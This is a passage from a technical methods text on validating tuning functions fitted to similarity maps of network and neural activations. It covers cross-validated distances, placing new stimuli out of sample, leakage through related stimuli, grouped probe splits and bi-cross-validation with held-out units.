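Variation between repeats also distorts the map. Suppose that p units respond to conditions i and j, and that the average pattern for each condition has an error variance of vᵢ or vⱼ in every unit. If the errors are independent, the expected squared distance is

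true squared distance + p(vᵢ + vⱼ).

Suppose a network has 50 units and three conditions have identical true patterns, but the error variances are 1, 1 and 4, perhaps because the third condition has more varied examples. The expected squared distance is 100 between the first two conditions and 250 between the third and each of the others. A map of these distances places the third condition well away from the other two, though the network doesn't distinguish them on average. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) warns that ordinary distance estimates can reflect the structure of the experiment instead of the structure of the representation. Errors correlated between some pairs of conditions have a similar effect.

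*Cross-validated distances* remove this bias. The analyst divides the repeats into two independent halves, a and b, and multiplies the difference between two conditions in one half by the same difference in the other:

(aᵢ − aⱼ) · (bᵢ − bⱼ).

Independent errors cancel on average, so the expected value is the true squared distance, which is zero for all three pairs in the example. Individual estimates can be negative, because an unbiased estimate of zero must sometimes fall below zero. According to *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020), the method gives distances a meaningful zero point but slightly increases their variance.

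The remedy works for Euclidean distance, but Bergey and colleagues used correlation distance. According to *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026), cross-validation can't eliminate the noise bias in correlation distance in the same way, although it can be useful for other purposes. Correlation distance can also make two stimuli that hardly affect the units look very different, because two patterns of pure noise have a correlation near 0 and therefore a distance near 1.

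Cross-validated distances improve the map, but testing the tuning functions still requires new measurements from a third set of repeats, because both halves of the data contributed to the coordinates. If a deterministic network receives one fixed input per row, the two halves are identical and the cross-validated distance equals the ordinary squared distance.

### Where the coordinates can come from

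Even with new stimuli, the analyst has to take the coordinates from a source that doesn't include the unit's responses to remove the overlap between the two.

| Source of coordinates | What it shares with the tested responses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The same units | The responses themselves | Part of the fit is guaranteed |
| Another layer | The stimuli, the training run and often much of the activation | Part of the guarantee can survive |
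| Another training run | The stimuli, and usually the architecture and training data | Equivalent networks can have different maps |
| Human similarity judgements | The stimuli | New stimuli need new judgements |
| Known stimulus parameters | The stimuli | The parameters may give the wrong distances |

#### Other layers and other training runs

Taking the coordinates from another layer resembles the between-area analysis in the brain, but in a transformer the residual stream after a layer still contains the stream before it. In the example of 50 random units, if the next layer adds unrelated random numbers with a quarter of the units' variance, the squared correlation between a unit's values before and after the addition is 0.8. A coordinate from the later stream then explains about 4.7 per cent of the variance in the earlier one, compared with 5.6 per cent for a coordinate from the earlier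 stream itself and 1.0 per cent for an unrelated coordinate. For random responses like these, the expected R² is a weighted average of 5.6 and 1.0 per cent, with the squared correlation as the weight on 5.6. An analyst who takes coordinates from a nearby layer should therefore report how strongly the two layers' activations correlate.

A separate training run doesn't have this problem. If the responses in both runs were structureless and unrelated, the expected R² would fall to 1.0 per cent. A good fit on new stimuli is then evidence that training repeatedly produces the same dimensions, although estimating how reliably it does so takes more than two runs.

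A poor fit is harder to interpret. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) describes neurons that encode positions on a ring, each responding over half of it. Shifting all the tuning curves by the same angle leaves the code equally good but changes the similarities between stimuli. A small example shows how much this can matter. Four neurons each respond with the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and their preferred position, or with 0 if the cosine is negative, and the stimuli are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

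If the preferred positions are the same four angles, each stimulus excites a single neuron and every pair of stimuli is √2 apart. The stimuli then form a tetrahedron, and the map does not show the ring. If the preferred positions are shifted by 45 degrees, each stimulus excites two neurons. Neighbouring stimuli are then 1 apart and opposite ones √2 apart, so the map is a square.

Now suppose these are two training runs. The square's two coordinates explain all the variance in the second run's units but only two-thirds in the first run's units. With four stimuli, two random coordinates would also explain two-thirds, so the fit across runs is at chance even though both networks encode the ring equally well. Four stimuli make this an extreme case, but it shows that a failure to transfer between runs does not prove the original map was an accident.

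#### Human judgements

Human judgements can supply coordinates without using the network. In *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024) tested such coordinates on brain scans. In an earlier project, 12,340 people had made 4.7 million choices, each time picking the odd one out of three objects. A model of these choices gives each of 1,854 objects a value on 66 dimensions, such as how animal-related or how round it is. Three other people then viewed 8,740 images of 720 objects in a scanner over 12 sessions.

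Contier and colleagues fitted each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the 66 dimensions, using 11 sessions to predict the twelfth. Most images appeared only once, so the held-out session contained mostly new images of familiar objects, as well as new measurements. The dimensions predicted responses across much of visual cortex, including the early areas. The researchers also compared 30 of the dimensions with a model of 52 object categories. In higher-level areas, these dimensions accounted for a median of 10 per cent of the explainable variance that the categories missed, whereas the categories accounted for only 2 per cent that the dimensions missed.

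This fit could have failed, and for some dimensions it partly did. The brain patterns for "hobby-related", for example, did not replicate well across the three people. Contier and colleagues take this as a sign that their procedure doesn't simply produce a consistent pattern for whatever dimension it is given. They also acknowledge that the dimensions come from a different group of people than the three who were scanned.

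The original model used only one photograph of each object, so it could not distinguish a green apple from a red one. To get coordinates for new images, Contier and colleagues trained a regression to predict the 66 dimensions from the activations of CLIP, a neural network trained on images and their captions. This causes no circularity for brain data, but if an analyst used the predicted values to describe the tuning of CLIP's own units, the coordinates would again be weighted sums of the network's responses.

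A model fitted only to judgements of particular images cannot place other images, as Avitan and Golan (2025) point out in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. Networks can place any image, but the analyst has to choose a network, and predictive accuracy is an unreliable guide. Avitan and Golan fitted a linear transformation of the activations of each of 20 vision networks to the same kind of odd-one-out judgements. They generated artificial judgements from each fitted network in turn, refitted all 20 to them, and checked whether the network that had produced the judgements predicted them best. Even with millions of judgements, it did so in fewer than 80 per cent of the simulations. One reason was that the fitted transformation changed the distances between images. A network that predicts people's choices well after such a fit may therefore have arranged the images quite differently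 before it.

#### Known stimulus parameters

If the experimenter generates the stimuli, the settings used to generate them can serve as coordinates. In *Inferotemporal neurons represent low-dimensional configurations of parameterized shapes*, Op de Beeck, Wagemans and Vogels (2001) drew 24 closed shapes in three groups of eight. Within each group, the shapes differed in the strengths of two wave-like components of their outline, and they formed a square when plotted by these strengths. They recorded 124 neurons in two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects.

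They did apply MDS to the distances between response patterns to make a map, but they used it to examine the whole population. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance in the similarities within each group. The shapes had the same order around the map as around the original square in two groups, and nearly the same order in the third. The arrangement was also closer to a square than to a circle.

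Op de Beeck and colleagues plotted each neuron's responses against position around the original square. The responses did not influence these positions, so nothing guaranteed a smooth curve. Yet among the cases with clear selectivity, most neurons had a single broad peak. To measure this, they split each curve into waves with one, two, three or four cycles around the square. In the median case, the one-cycle wave was 1.9 times as large as the largest of the others. With eight independent Gaussian responses, the one-cycle wave would be the largest at most a third of the time.

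The map agreed with the parameters, but not in exact distances. In one group the neurons were more sensitive to changes in the vertical parameter than in the horizontal one, and in another group one shape lay closer to the centre than its parameters implied. The similarity judgements of two other monkeys deviated in the same way, so these deviations were not just recording errors. Distances computed from the neurons' responses predicted the monkeys' judgements better than distances computed from the pixels did.

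Such deviations affect tuning functions because a Gaussian's width depends on the distances. If the units are more sensitive to the vertical parameter, a tuning function that is circular on the neural map is flattened on the parameter square, and a circular Gaussian fits it badly. The analyst can allow a separate width for each axis, which adds a parameter per unit, or stretch one axis by the same factor for all units. That factor comes from the responses, so the analyst has to estimate it on the training stimuli and keep it fixed for the test.

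## Testing on stimuli that did not shape the space

Bergey and colleagues retested only with photographs that were already on the map. To test on new stimuli, an analyst needs a rule that places a stimulus on a finished map without moving those already there. With such a rule, the test has six steps.

1. Split the stimuli into a training part and a test part.
2. Compute each unit's mean and the map from the training stimuli alone.
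3. Fit each unit's tuning function to the training stimuli.
4. Place each test stimulus on the map with the fixed rule.
5. Enter its coordinates into the tuning functions to predict the units' responses.
6. Compare the predictions with the actual responses.

The score is again R², except that the denominator now uses the test responses' deviations from the unit's training mean, because the test mean isn't known when predicting the test responses. An R² of zero then means that the tuning function does no better than always predicting the unit's average training response.

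Cross-validation repeats the six steps, holding out a different part of the stimuli each time, for example 20 of 100 stimuli in each of five rounds. Each round produces its own map, which may be flipped or rotated relative to the others, so the analyst can't average coordinates across rounds. But the predictions are ordinary activations, so the analyst can add up the squared errors from all five rounds before dividing.

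### Placing a new stimulus

For PCA the rule is short. Subtract the training means from the new responses and apply the training weights:

zₘ = Σⱼ Vⱼₘ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ).

Classical MDS starts from distances, so its rule has to use distances too. Trosset, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Embedding with Proximity Data*, trace the problem to J. C. Gower, who asked in 1968 how to add a point to an existing diagram. Let dᵢ be the distance from the new stimulus to training stimulus i, and let mᵢ be the mean squared distance from stimulus i to all the training stimuli, itself included. If the training coordinates have a mean of zero, one version of the rule is

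zₘ = −½ · Σᵢ zᵢₘ(dᵢ² − mᵢ) / Σᵢ zᵢₘ².

The ruler for one, two, three and five dots has positions 0, 3, 6 and 12. If a picture of four dots produces the responses 4, 6 and 2, its distances to the other pictures are 9, 6, 3 and 3. The formula gives 3.75, and adding back the ruler's mean of 5.25 puts the picture at 9, halfway between three and five dots.

With Euclidean distances, the MDS rule gives the same position as the PCA rule. The MDS rule also works with other distance measures, so an analyst could use a new photograph's correlation distances to the training photographs to place it in a space like that of Bergey and colleagues.

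Both rules are forms of *projection*, which keeps the axes fixed and ignores any difference at right angles to them. Trosset and colleagues compare it with *restricted reconstruction*, which keeps the distances between the old points but lets the axes turn to fit the new one. Their example has two old points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which a one-dimensional map puts at −1 and 1. If a new point is added at (0, 9), projection puts it at 0, between the old points. Restricted reconstruction puts it at about 9 or −9, which fit equally well. Trosset and colleagues don't consider either method better in general. For tuning functions, projection is the safer choice, because a slope fitted along the old axis doesn't apply to an axis that has turned. The analyst should also report how far each test stimulus lies from the map, because after projection the point at (0, 9) can't be told apart from one that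 started at (0, 0).

New points are harder to place in other kinds of map. For least-squares MDS, *High Performance Out-of-sample Embedding Techniques for Multidimensional Scaling* (2021) fixes the old points and searches for the position whose distances to them best match the given dissimilarities. Non-metric MDS uses only the rank order of the dissimilarities, and the 2021 paper notes that researchers have studied placement for it very little. Standard t-SNE, which tries to keep each point's near neighbours close, returns positions but no rule for placing new points. UMAP, which has a similar aim, has software that can place new points against a fixed map, but the result depends on a further round of optimisation.

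Rerunning any of these methods with the test stimuli included is not a substitute, because those stimuli then help shape the map. The old points may also move, in which case the tuning functions no longer apply. An analyst can still use a t-SNE plot as an illustration and run the test in a PCA or classical MDS space.

### The response that helps to place its own stimulus

A fixed rule doesn't remove all the circularity, because it places a new stimulus using the network's responses, including the response that the tuning function then has to predict.

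Suppose three units each have a training mean of 0 and a weight of 1/√3 on a single shared coordinate. A test stimulus produces the responses (3, 0, 0), so its coordinate is 3/√3, or √3. A linear tuning function multiplies the coordinate by the unit's weight, so the model "predicts" 1 for the first unit. This is closer to the actual response of 3 than the training mean is, but it comes entirely from that unit's own response, because the other two responses were 0.

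The model also wrongly predicts 1 for the other two units. The squared errors are 4, 1 and 1, compared with 9, 0 and 0 for guessing the mean. The total falls from 9 to 6, so R² is one-third even though the example contains no relationship between the units.

The general result follows from the training weights. With PCA coordinates and linear tuning, the model's prediction for unit j includes the unit's own response multiplied by

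gⱼ = Vⱼ₁² + … + Vⱼₖ².

If the test responses are independent noise with equal variance, the expected squared error is (1 − gⱼ)² times that variance from the unit's own response and gⱼ(1 − gⱼ) times it from the other units. These add up to 1 − gⱼ, so the expected R² is gⱼ. The squares in each column of V add up to 1, so the gⱼ of all p units add up to k. The average spurious R² is therefore

k/p.

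For 50 units and one coordinate, that is 2 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent on the stimuli used for fitting. New stimuli remove the chance fit and the advantage of searching for the best direction, but not the advantage of computing the coordinate from the responses. In the example with 20 training stimuli, 4,096 units and ten coordinates, k/p is 0.24 per cent, so new stimuli solve nearly the whole problem on average for a wide layer.

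The average effect across units can be small even when the effect on one unit is large. Suppose that one of the 50 random units has 100 times the variance of the others. The first component will then nearly coincide with that unit, and the unit's held-out R² will be above 99 per cent because the model is predicting its response from a coordinate that is almost the same as the response. This can happen in practice, since residual streams often contain a few dimensions that vary far more than the rest. Scaling every unit to the same training variance prevents this case, but removing the effect altogether requires a placement that leaves out the target unit, which the next section describes.

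### Choosing the dimensions, the distance and the tuning form

An analyst usually tries several versions of the analysis. If the analyst uses the test stimuli to choose which version to report, those stimuli are no longer held out. For example, five values of k, two distance measures and two tuning forms make 20 combinations. If all 20 are equally useless and their scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best one will score about 3.7 points too high on average.

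The remedy is to split the training stimuli again. With 80 training stimuli, the analyst might build the map and fit the tuning functions on 60, score every combination on the other 20, and repeat until each stimulus has been held out once. The analyst then refits the winning combination to all 80 and scores it once on the outer test stimuli. Different outer rounds may choose different combinations, so the final score applies to the whole procedure, including the selection step.

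Researchers who study *probes*, simple models that predict a property of a network's input or output from its activations, already work this way. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe to predict, before a language model wrote any code, whether the code would be correct. It chose the layer and the strength of the penalty on large weights using only the training data in each outer round of cross-validation. The probe reached an AUC of 0.881, where AUC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which had only 100 prompts for a probe with 8,192 inputs, also chose the penalty in an inner round of cross-validation.

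Choosing the number of dimensions, k, needs more care, because projection favours larger maps. Perry (2009), in *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning*, considers leaving out some rows of a matrix, computing the components from the remaining rows, and reconstructing the omitted rows by projecting them onto those components. The error decreases as k grows, whatever the true model, because each added component reproduces a little more of the response it is supposed to predict. In the three-unit example, k = 3 would give perfect predictions for any test stimulus.

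Choosing k with an inner split that uses this placement would therefore tend to give the largest k available. The analyst can still use the split to compare tuning forms at the same k. To choose k, the analyst should either fix it before looking at the responses or leave the target unit out of the placement in the inner split as well.

### Information that crosses the split

The simplest leak comes from computing something on the full data before splitting it. If an analyst draws the PCA map from all 100 random stimuli, fits the tuning functions to 80 and scores them on the other 20, the expected R² is between 3 and 4 per cent instead of 2. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised pre-processing* (2019) describes an earlier study of gene data that compared preprocessing the full data set with preprocessing only the training part. The earlier study found no substantial bias for one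 multi-step normalisation method, but PCA on the full set gave overly optimistic scores.

Even centring can leak information about a held-out stimulus. If an analyst holds out one stimulus of 100 but computes the mean response from all of them, the response to be predicted makes up 1 per cent of that mean. Using this mean as the prediction gives a squared error 2 per cent lower than using the mean of the other 99. With 20 stimuli, the error is almost 10 per cent lower.

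Software can also use test stimuli in the computation without the user noticing. Isomap, a relative of classical MDS, measures distance along paths that run from point to point through the data. In its demonstration of placing new points, *Multidimensional Scaling, Sammon Mapping, and Isomap* allowed the paths to run through other test points, because restricting them to training points was difficult to implement. The authors thought this explained a slight shift in the result. This is harmless in a demonstration, but in a test it would make the position of one test stimulus depend on the others.

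Similar stimuli on both sides of the split leak information from training to test, and careful computation can't fix this. If each of the 100 random stimuli had an exact copy in the test set, the held-out R² would rise back to the training R², because a Gaussian narrow enough to cover one training stimulus would also predict its copy perfectly. The analyst has to keep related stimuli on the same side of the split.

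| Related stimuli | Keep together |
|---|---|
| Near-identical photographs | Every photograph of the same scene |
| Crops, flips and recoloured copies | All versions of one original |
| Tokens in running text | All tokens from one document |
| Sentences built from a template | All sentences from that template |
| Sentences that differ in one word | Both members of the pair |

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) shows how to build such a split for templates. It fills 340 contexts, such as a profession in a particular sentence frame, with contrasting words such as "man" and "woman". No context appears in both training and test sets, and the two members of a pair stay together. The paper also replaces some templates with paraphrases to check whether the result depends on the templates' regular wording.

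### What grouped splits have changed

Several recent studies of probes report results for both a random split and a grouped one. Probes predict a property from activations, whereas tuning functions predict activations from coordinates, but for either one a random split puts related stimuli in both the training and test sets.

The effect can be large. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect wrong answers to questions about scientists, with several questions about each person. With Llama, on questions where the model knew the relevant facts, a hidden-state probe reached an AUC of 0.904 when the researchers split the questions at random. When they kept all questions about a person together, it reached 0.765 in their table and 0.730 in their text. They note that the random-split scores came from single test sets and the grouped scores from five-fold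 cross-validation. The grouping may therefore not explain the whole drop. Their own detector, which removes words from the question and measures how the answer changes, lost only about one point in the same comparison.

Matched pairs can have an even stronger effect. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tried to predict which of two replies people preferred. The data set contained each pair twice, once as the difference between the two replies' activations and once as the negative of that difference. A probe was right 84.5 per cent of the time when the data were split by row and about 61 per cent when they were split by pair, although the second figure also reflects a correction to how the texts were cut.

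Leaks can also lower a score. A second probe in the same study judged single replies. For 74 per cent of the test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set with the opposite label, and accuracy was 21.75 per cent, well below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found the same pattern with pairs of nearly identical prompts that had opposite labels. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244 with a random split and 0.56 with a split by pair. The best layer reached about 0.88, so an analyst who chose a layer by the leaky scores could have chosen badly. Tuning functions don't involve opposite labels, and two nearly identical prompts usually produce nearly identical activations, so a leak will normally raise their score.

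Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison for tokens from a single text, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six language models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a letter at each step. They then trained a linear probe on the activations to predict the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. These probabilities change slowly, so randomly splitting positions into training and test sets puts each test position close to similar training positions.

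They therefore tried two stricter splits. In one, they trained the probe on a continuous block of the string and tested it on the rest. In the other, they tested it on a different string from the same process.

| Split | Median R², 240 combinations | One slow process, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 0.986 | 0.88 |
| Continuous block | 0.970 | 0.64 |
| Different string | 0.976 | 0.74 |

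The random split made little difference in most cases, but it considerably inflated the estimated fit for the slow process. Balcells and colleagues suggest that a short stretch of this process covers too little of the space to train a good probe. If so, part of the drop is due to poorer training data rather than a leak, but they haven't tested this.

In another case, grouping changed almost nothing. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, trained probes to detect a wrong intermediate result in arithmetic problems. Each problem appeared in a correct version and one or more corrupted versions. Keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the split changed the AUC by no more than 0.003. So the size of a leak is hard to guess beforehand, and the grouped split takes little effort to run.

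Grouping can't remove a cue that all the groups share. In the study of code correctness, prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, and removing the linear effect of length from every activation lowered the probe's AUC from 0.881 to 0.842. A similarity space can likewise have an axis that mostly follows length, and tuning to that axis will carry over to new documents even though it isn't tuning to meaning.

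### Between the training stimuli and beyond them

An analyst who uses a grouped split must still decide how much the test stimuli should differ from the training stimuli. Suppose the stimuli are pictures of one to 20 dots, with many arrangements of each number. Holding out some arrangements of each number tests whether the tuning holds for new layouts. Holding out every picture of seven dots tests *interpolation*, because pictures of six and eight dots remain in the training set. Holding out all pictures with more than 15 dots tests *extrapolation*, or whether the tuning continues outside the range used to build the map.

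Interpolation is an easier test than extrapolation, and very different tuning functions can pass it. The wide bell centred at 10 looked nearly straight in the earlier example, where the map ran from −1 to 1. At position 20, the bell is back to its height at 0, while a straight line predicts three times that height. An analyst can distinguish the two only by testing stimuli far outside the training range. An analyst who claims that units respond most strongly at particular places on the map needs training stimuli on both sides of each peak.

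Successful interpolation doesn't show that every point on the map represents something. Language models' activations for the seven weekdays form a ring, and earlier work had fitted a smooth curve through them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested whether the arcs between the days represent anything, using times of day, uncertainty between two days, and natural text. The evidence favoured seven separate states over a continuous ring. A tuning function fitted to six days might predict the response to the seventh very well, but this would support a claim only about the weekdays, not about the points between them.

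When stimuli fall into categories such as animals and tools, the strictest split holds out a whole category. Goel and colleagues trained their probe on four of five types of arithmetic error and tested it on the fifth. The AUC stayed above 0.91 for every type, which is evidence that these five types share an error signal. *Latent Undertow* (2026) held out each of 29 data sets in turn. The best type of probe had a mean AUC of 0.918 over the seven held-out sets that contained both classes, compared with 0.998 on data from familiar sources. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out data sets, but only about 0.01 across random folds. A good result on one held-out category may therefore depend heavily on which category was held out.

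When tuning functions fail on a held-out category, they may be wrong, or the training stimuli may never have varied along the dimension that sets the new category apart. In the second case, projection puts the new stimuli among the old ones, like the point at (0, 9), and the tuning functions predict ordinary responses for them. The distance of the test stimuli from the map helps distinguish the two explanations. If the new category lies much further from the map than held-out stimuli from familiar categories do, the map lacks a dimension, and the failure doesn't show that the tuning functions are wrong.

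## Testing on units that did not shape the space

A test on new stimuli still contains one circular step, because each unit's response helps place the stimulus on the map that the analyst then uses to predict that response. To remove this step, the analyst has to build the map without the units being tested.

### New units, same stimuli

The simplest way is to split the columns of the activation matrix and keep all the rows. With 50 units, the analyst might draw the map from 40 of them, fit tuning functions to the other ten, and repeat this with a different ten each time until all 50 have a score.

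Neuroscientists use a similar check to catch a failure that *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (2023) describes as common in models that summarise brain recordings with a few hidden variables. The hidden variables reproduce the firing rates of the neurons used to infer them, but not those of held-out neurons.

If all 50 units are random noise, a map drawn from 40 of them has nothing to do with the other ten. The expected R² is then the same as for random coordinates,

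k/(n − 1),

which is 1.0 per cent for 100 stimuli and one coordinate. All of this is ordinary overfitting, because the analyst scores each tuning function on the stimuli used to fit it.

For linear tuning, adjusted R² now removes the overfitting on average, because the tested responses had no influence on the coordinates. This test is therefore enough for an analyst who fixed k in advance and only wants to know whether other units follow the map on these stimuli. Gaussian tuning has no such simple correction, and a claim about other stimuli also requires new stimuli.

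### New units and new stimuli

A double split divides both the rows and the columns, which cuts the activation matrix into four blocks.

| | Retained units | New units |
|---|---|---|
| Training stimuli | D | C |
| New stimuli | B | A |

Block D supplies the map, C the tuning functions of the new units, and B the positions of the new stimuli. The analyst uses A only for scoring. With linear tuning, one formula gives all the predictions:

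Â = B D⁺ C.

Here D⁺ is the *pseudo-inverse* of the rank-k version of D, which plays the part that 1/d plays for a number d. To compute it, the analyst takes the singular value decomposition of D, keeps the first k components, and writes

D⁺ = Vₖ Sₖ⁻¹ Uₖᵀ.

The prediction is then the product of BVₖ, which contains the new stimuli's coordinates, and Sₖ⁻¹UₖᵀC, which contains the slopes from regressing the new units on the training coordinates. Any linear tuning function multiplies coordinates by slopes in this way. Before the calculation, the analyst subtracts each unit's training mean from all its responses, and afterward adds it back to the predictions.

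In the smallest case, each block is a single number. If B = 2, C = 6 and D = 4, the prediction is 2 × ¼ × 6 = 3. The retained unit responds half as strongly to the new stimulus as to the training stimulus, so the formula predicts that the new unit will do the same. (This case leaves out the means, because a single training response minus its own mean would be 0.)

The dot pictures illustrate the formula with the means included. The held-out picture has five dots, and the held-out unit is unit 3. The training means of units 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 2 and 6. The responses of units 1 and 2 are 1 and 2 above their means for three dots, and 3 and 6 above for five dots, three times as much. Unit 3's response to three dots is 2 below its mean, so its predicted response to five dots is 6 below, or 0, which matches the actual response.

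Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, prove that the prediction is exact whenever the full matrix and D both have rank k. The prediction can fail if D has lower rank. Suppose one unit responds to one stimulus and every other entry is 0. The full matrix has rank 1, but if the analyst holds out that entry, the other blocks contain only zeros and the prediction is 0. Owen and Perry consider this a strength, since nobody could reasonably predict the entry from the rest. However, a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active for a single stimulus will score badly even if its response is meaningful.

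Gaussian tuning has no single formula, but the same blocks work in steps.

1. Compute the map from D.
2. Fit each new unit's Gaussian to its responses in C, using the training stimuli's coordinates.
3. Place the new stimuli on the map using B.
4. Enter their coordinates into the Gaussians and compare the predictions with A.

The analyst repeats this for every pairing of a stimulus group with a unit group, so that each entry of the matrix gets one prediction, and then sums the squared errors.

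In pure noise, A is independent of the other three blocks. A prediction from them is therefore unrelated to the actual response, and its own variance only adds to the error. With one coordinate and linear tuning, Owen and Perry's approximation for the added error, as a share of the noise variance, is

1 / (√a + √b)²,

where a is the number of training stimuli and b the number of retained units. If the analyst holds out a fifth of the stimuli and a fifth of the units in the example with 100 stimuli and 50 units, a is 80 and b is 40. The added error is then 0.4 per cent, so the expected R² is slightly below zero.

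| Expected R² for pure noise, linear tuning | 100 stimuli, 50 units, k = 1 | 20 stimuli, 4,096 units, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No split | about 5.6% | 55–56% |
| New stimuli only | 2.0% | 0.24% |
| New units only | 1.0% | 52.6% |
| New stimuli and new units | about −0.4% | about −0.3% |

### How much to hold out

Owen and Perry call the method *bi-cross-validation* and designed it to choose the number of dimensions. It extends a procedure that Gabriel published in 2002 and that crop scientists had used on tables of yields by plant type and environment. Gabriel held out one entry at a time, together with the rest of its row and column, while Owen and Perry hold out whole blocks, which takes far less computation.

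In Owen and Perry's simulations, holding out small blocks tended to give too many dimensions, and holding out large blocks too few. One simulated matrix had 1,000 rows, 1,000 columns and a 50-dimensional signal so weak that the most accurate reconstruction of it kept no dimensions. Holding out half the rows and half the columns gave zero dimensions every time, while holding out a fifth of each gave 42.6 on average. Owen and Perry recommend dividing the rows into two or three groups, and the columns likewise.

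Choosing k and scoring tuning functions call for different splits. A map drawn from only half the units and half the stimuli is less accurate, so its score will usually understate how well a map from the full data would predict. Smaller held-out blocks are therefore reasonable for the final score. To choose k, the analyst can run bi-cross-validation inside block D, which contains neither the test stimuli nor the test units, and then score the chosen k once on A.

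The choice may still be uncertain, because a superfluous dimension raises the prediction error so little. Owen and Perry applied the method to a study of ageing kidneys, with 133 tissue samples and 44,928 measurements of gene activity. The error was lowest at 41 dimensions, but the curve had flattened well before that. An analyst with such a curve should report the range of k that gives about equally low error.

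### Leaving out scattered entries

Wold proposed an older alternative in 1978 that removes single entries scattered over the whole matrix. The analyst then has to fit a map to a matrix with gaps. One way is to fix the coordinates and fit the slopes to the remaining entries, then fix the slopes and refit the coordinates, and repeat until the values settle.

Holding out scattered entries also passes the test on pure noise, because the held-out responses are independent of the rest and cannot be predicted from them. Owen and Perry expect this approach to work, though it may overfit. They prefer holding out blocks, partly because standard algorithms are guaranteed to find the best low-rank fit to a complete block.

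For tuning functions, a more important difference is whether the test uses new stimuli or units. When the analyst removes scattered entries, every stimulus and every unit still helps to shape the map through its other entries. A good score shows that the removed entries can be predicted from the rest of the matrix, but it doesn't show that the map extends to a new photograph or unit. Near-identical photographs also leak information about a removed entry, because the unit's response to the near-copy usually remains in the training data.

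A held-out entry can easily influence its own prediction, as it does in a 1982 method by Eastment and Krzanowski. The method computes one decomposition without the entry's row and another without its column, then combines them. Because the sign of each component is arbitrary, the signs have to be matched across the two decompositions. Eastment and Krzanowski matched them using a decomposition of the full matrix, which includes the held-out entry. In Owen and Perry's simulation with a ten-dimensional signal, this method chose about 20 dimensions, the maximum allowed, while Gabriel's method chose only slightly too many.

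### Held-out neurons in brain recordings

Neuroscientists routinely use held-out neurons to test *latent variable models*, which explain the activity of many neurons by a few hidden variables. *Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (Pei, Ye and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a public competition with four sets of recordings from monkeys. It divides both the neurons and the trials, which gives the same four blocks. For the test trials, competitors receive only the retained neurons' activity and must predict the firing rates of the held-out neurons. The correct answers stay on a private server, so nobody can tune a model to them directly.

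The main score, *co-smoothing*, measures how much more likely the observed spikes are under the predicted rates than under each neuron's mean rate. As with held-out R², a score of zero means the predictions are no better than the mean.

Co-smoothing uses block C differently from bi-cross-validation. *When predict can also explain* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which training adjusts the hidden variables to predict the held-out neurons on the training trials. Those neurons therefore help shape the space, whereas in bi-cross-validation only block D does. A new trial can also repeat an earlier condition. In one of the benchmark's recordings, a monkey reached through 108 arrangements of targets and barriers, repeating each many times.

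Dabholkar and Barak tested whether a model with a good co-smoothing score, meaning that it predicts held-out neurons well, has found the right hidden variables. They generated data from a simple system that cycles through four states, and trained 400 models with 4 to 15 states on the data. All the models predicted held-out neurons well, and the true states could be recovered from each of them with similar accuracy. But the accuracy of recovering a model's states from the true states varied widely. Some models contained extra states and transitions, which hardly affected the co-smoothing score because the extra states predicted the same neural activity as real ones.

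Their remedy is to freeze the model and use only a few trials to fit the link from its hidden states to another group of neurons, which were not used in training. A model with extra states has to divide the same few observations among more states, so its predictions get worse. Among the models with nearly the best co-smoothing scores, this *few-shot* score distinguished those with extra states.

The idea also applies to similarity spaces. In the noise example, the penalty for a useless dimension is only 0.4 percentage points because 80 stimuli determine each slope quite precisely. If the analyst fitted the new units' slopes to ten of those stimuli, the penalty would be at least eight times as large and much easier to detect.

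### Why new units can be easy to predict

Units in the same layer share their inputs, so they often vary together regardless of what the network has learned. For example, suppose pictures differ only in brightness and size, and each of 50 units in an untrained layer adds up these two quantities with random weights. After mean subtraction, the activation matrix has rank 2, so a two-dimensional map predicts new units on new pictures with an R² of 1. This score is correct, but it reflects the units' shared inputs rather than training.

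Testing on held-out units also doesn't show that the map's axes mean anything. Rotating the map leaves every prediction unchanged, because the slopes, or the centres of circular Gaussians, rotate with it. The axes could be brightness and size or two arbitrary mixtures of them. To name an axis, the analyst has to compare it with a property measured independently of the network.

Pei and colleagues chose co-smoothing for a related reason. Different assumptions can lead to different latent variable models that all seem correct, and the team wanted a score that was largely neutral between them. This is useful in a competition, but the winning score therefore can't show which interpretation of the hidden variables is right.

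Comparing linear and Gaussian tuning functions is more informative than a single score, because shared inputs improve the predictions of both. If Gaussians predict block A clearly better than linear functions of the same coordinates, this is evidence that the new units' responses vary nonlinearly across the space, which low-rank activity alone doesn't explain.

Near-copies cause a different problem because they bring back the circularity that the split was meant to remove. If 25 independent random units each have an exact copy, and the map comes from the originals while the test uses the copies, then the map places each stimulus using the same response values that are tested. The expected R² on new stimuli is k/25 for k coordinates, or 4 per cent for one, the same as without a unit split.

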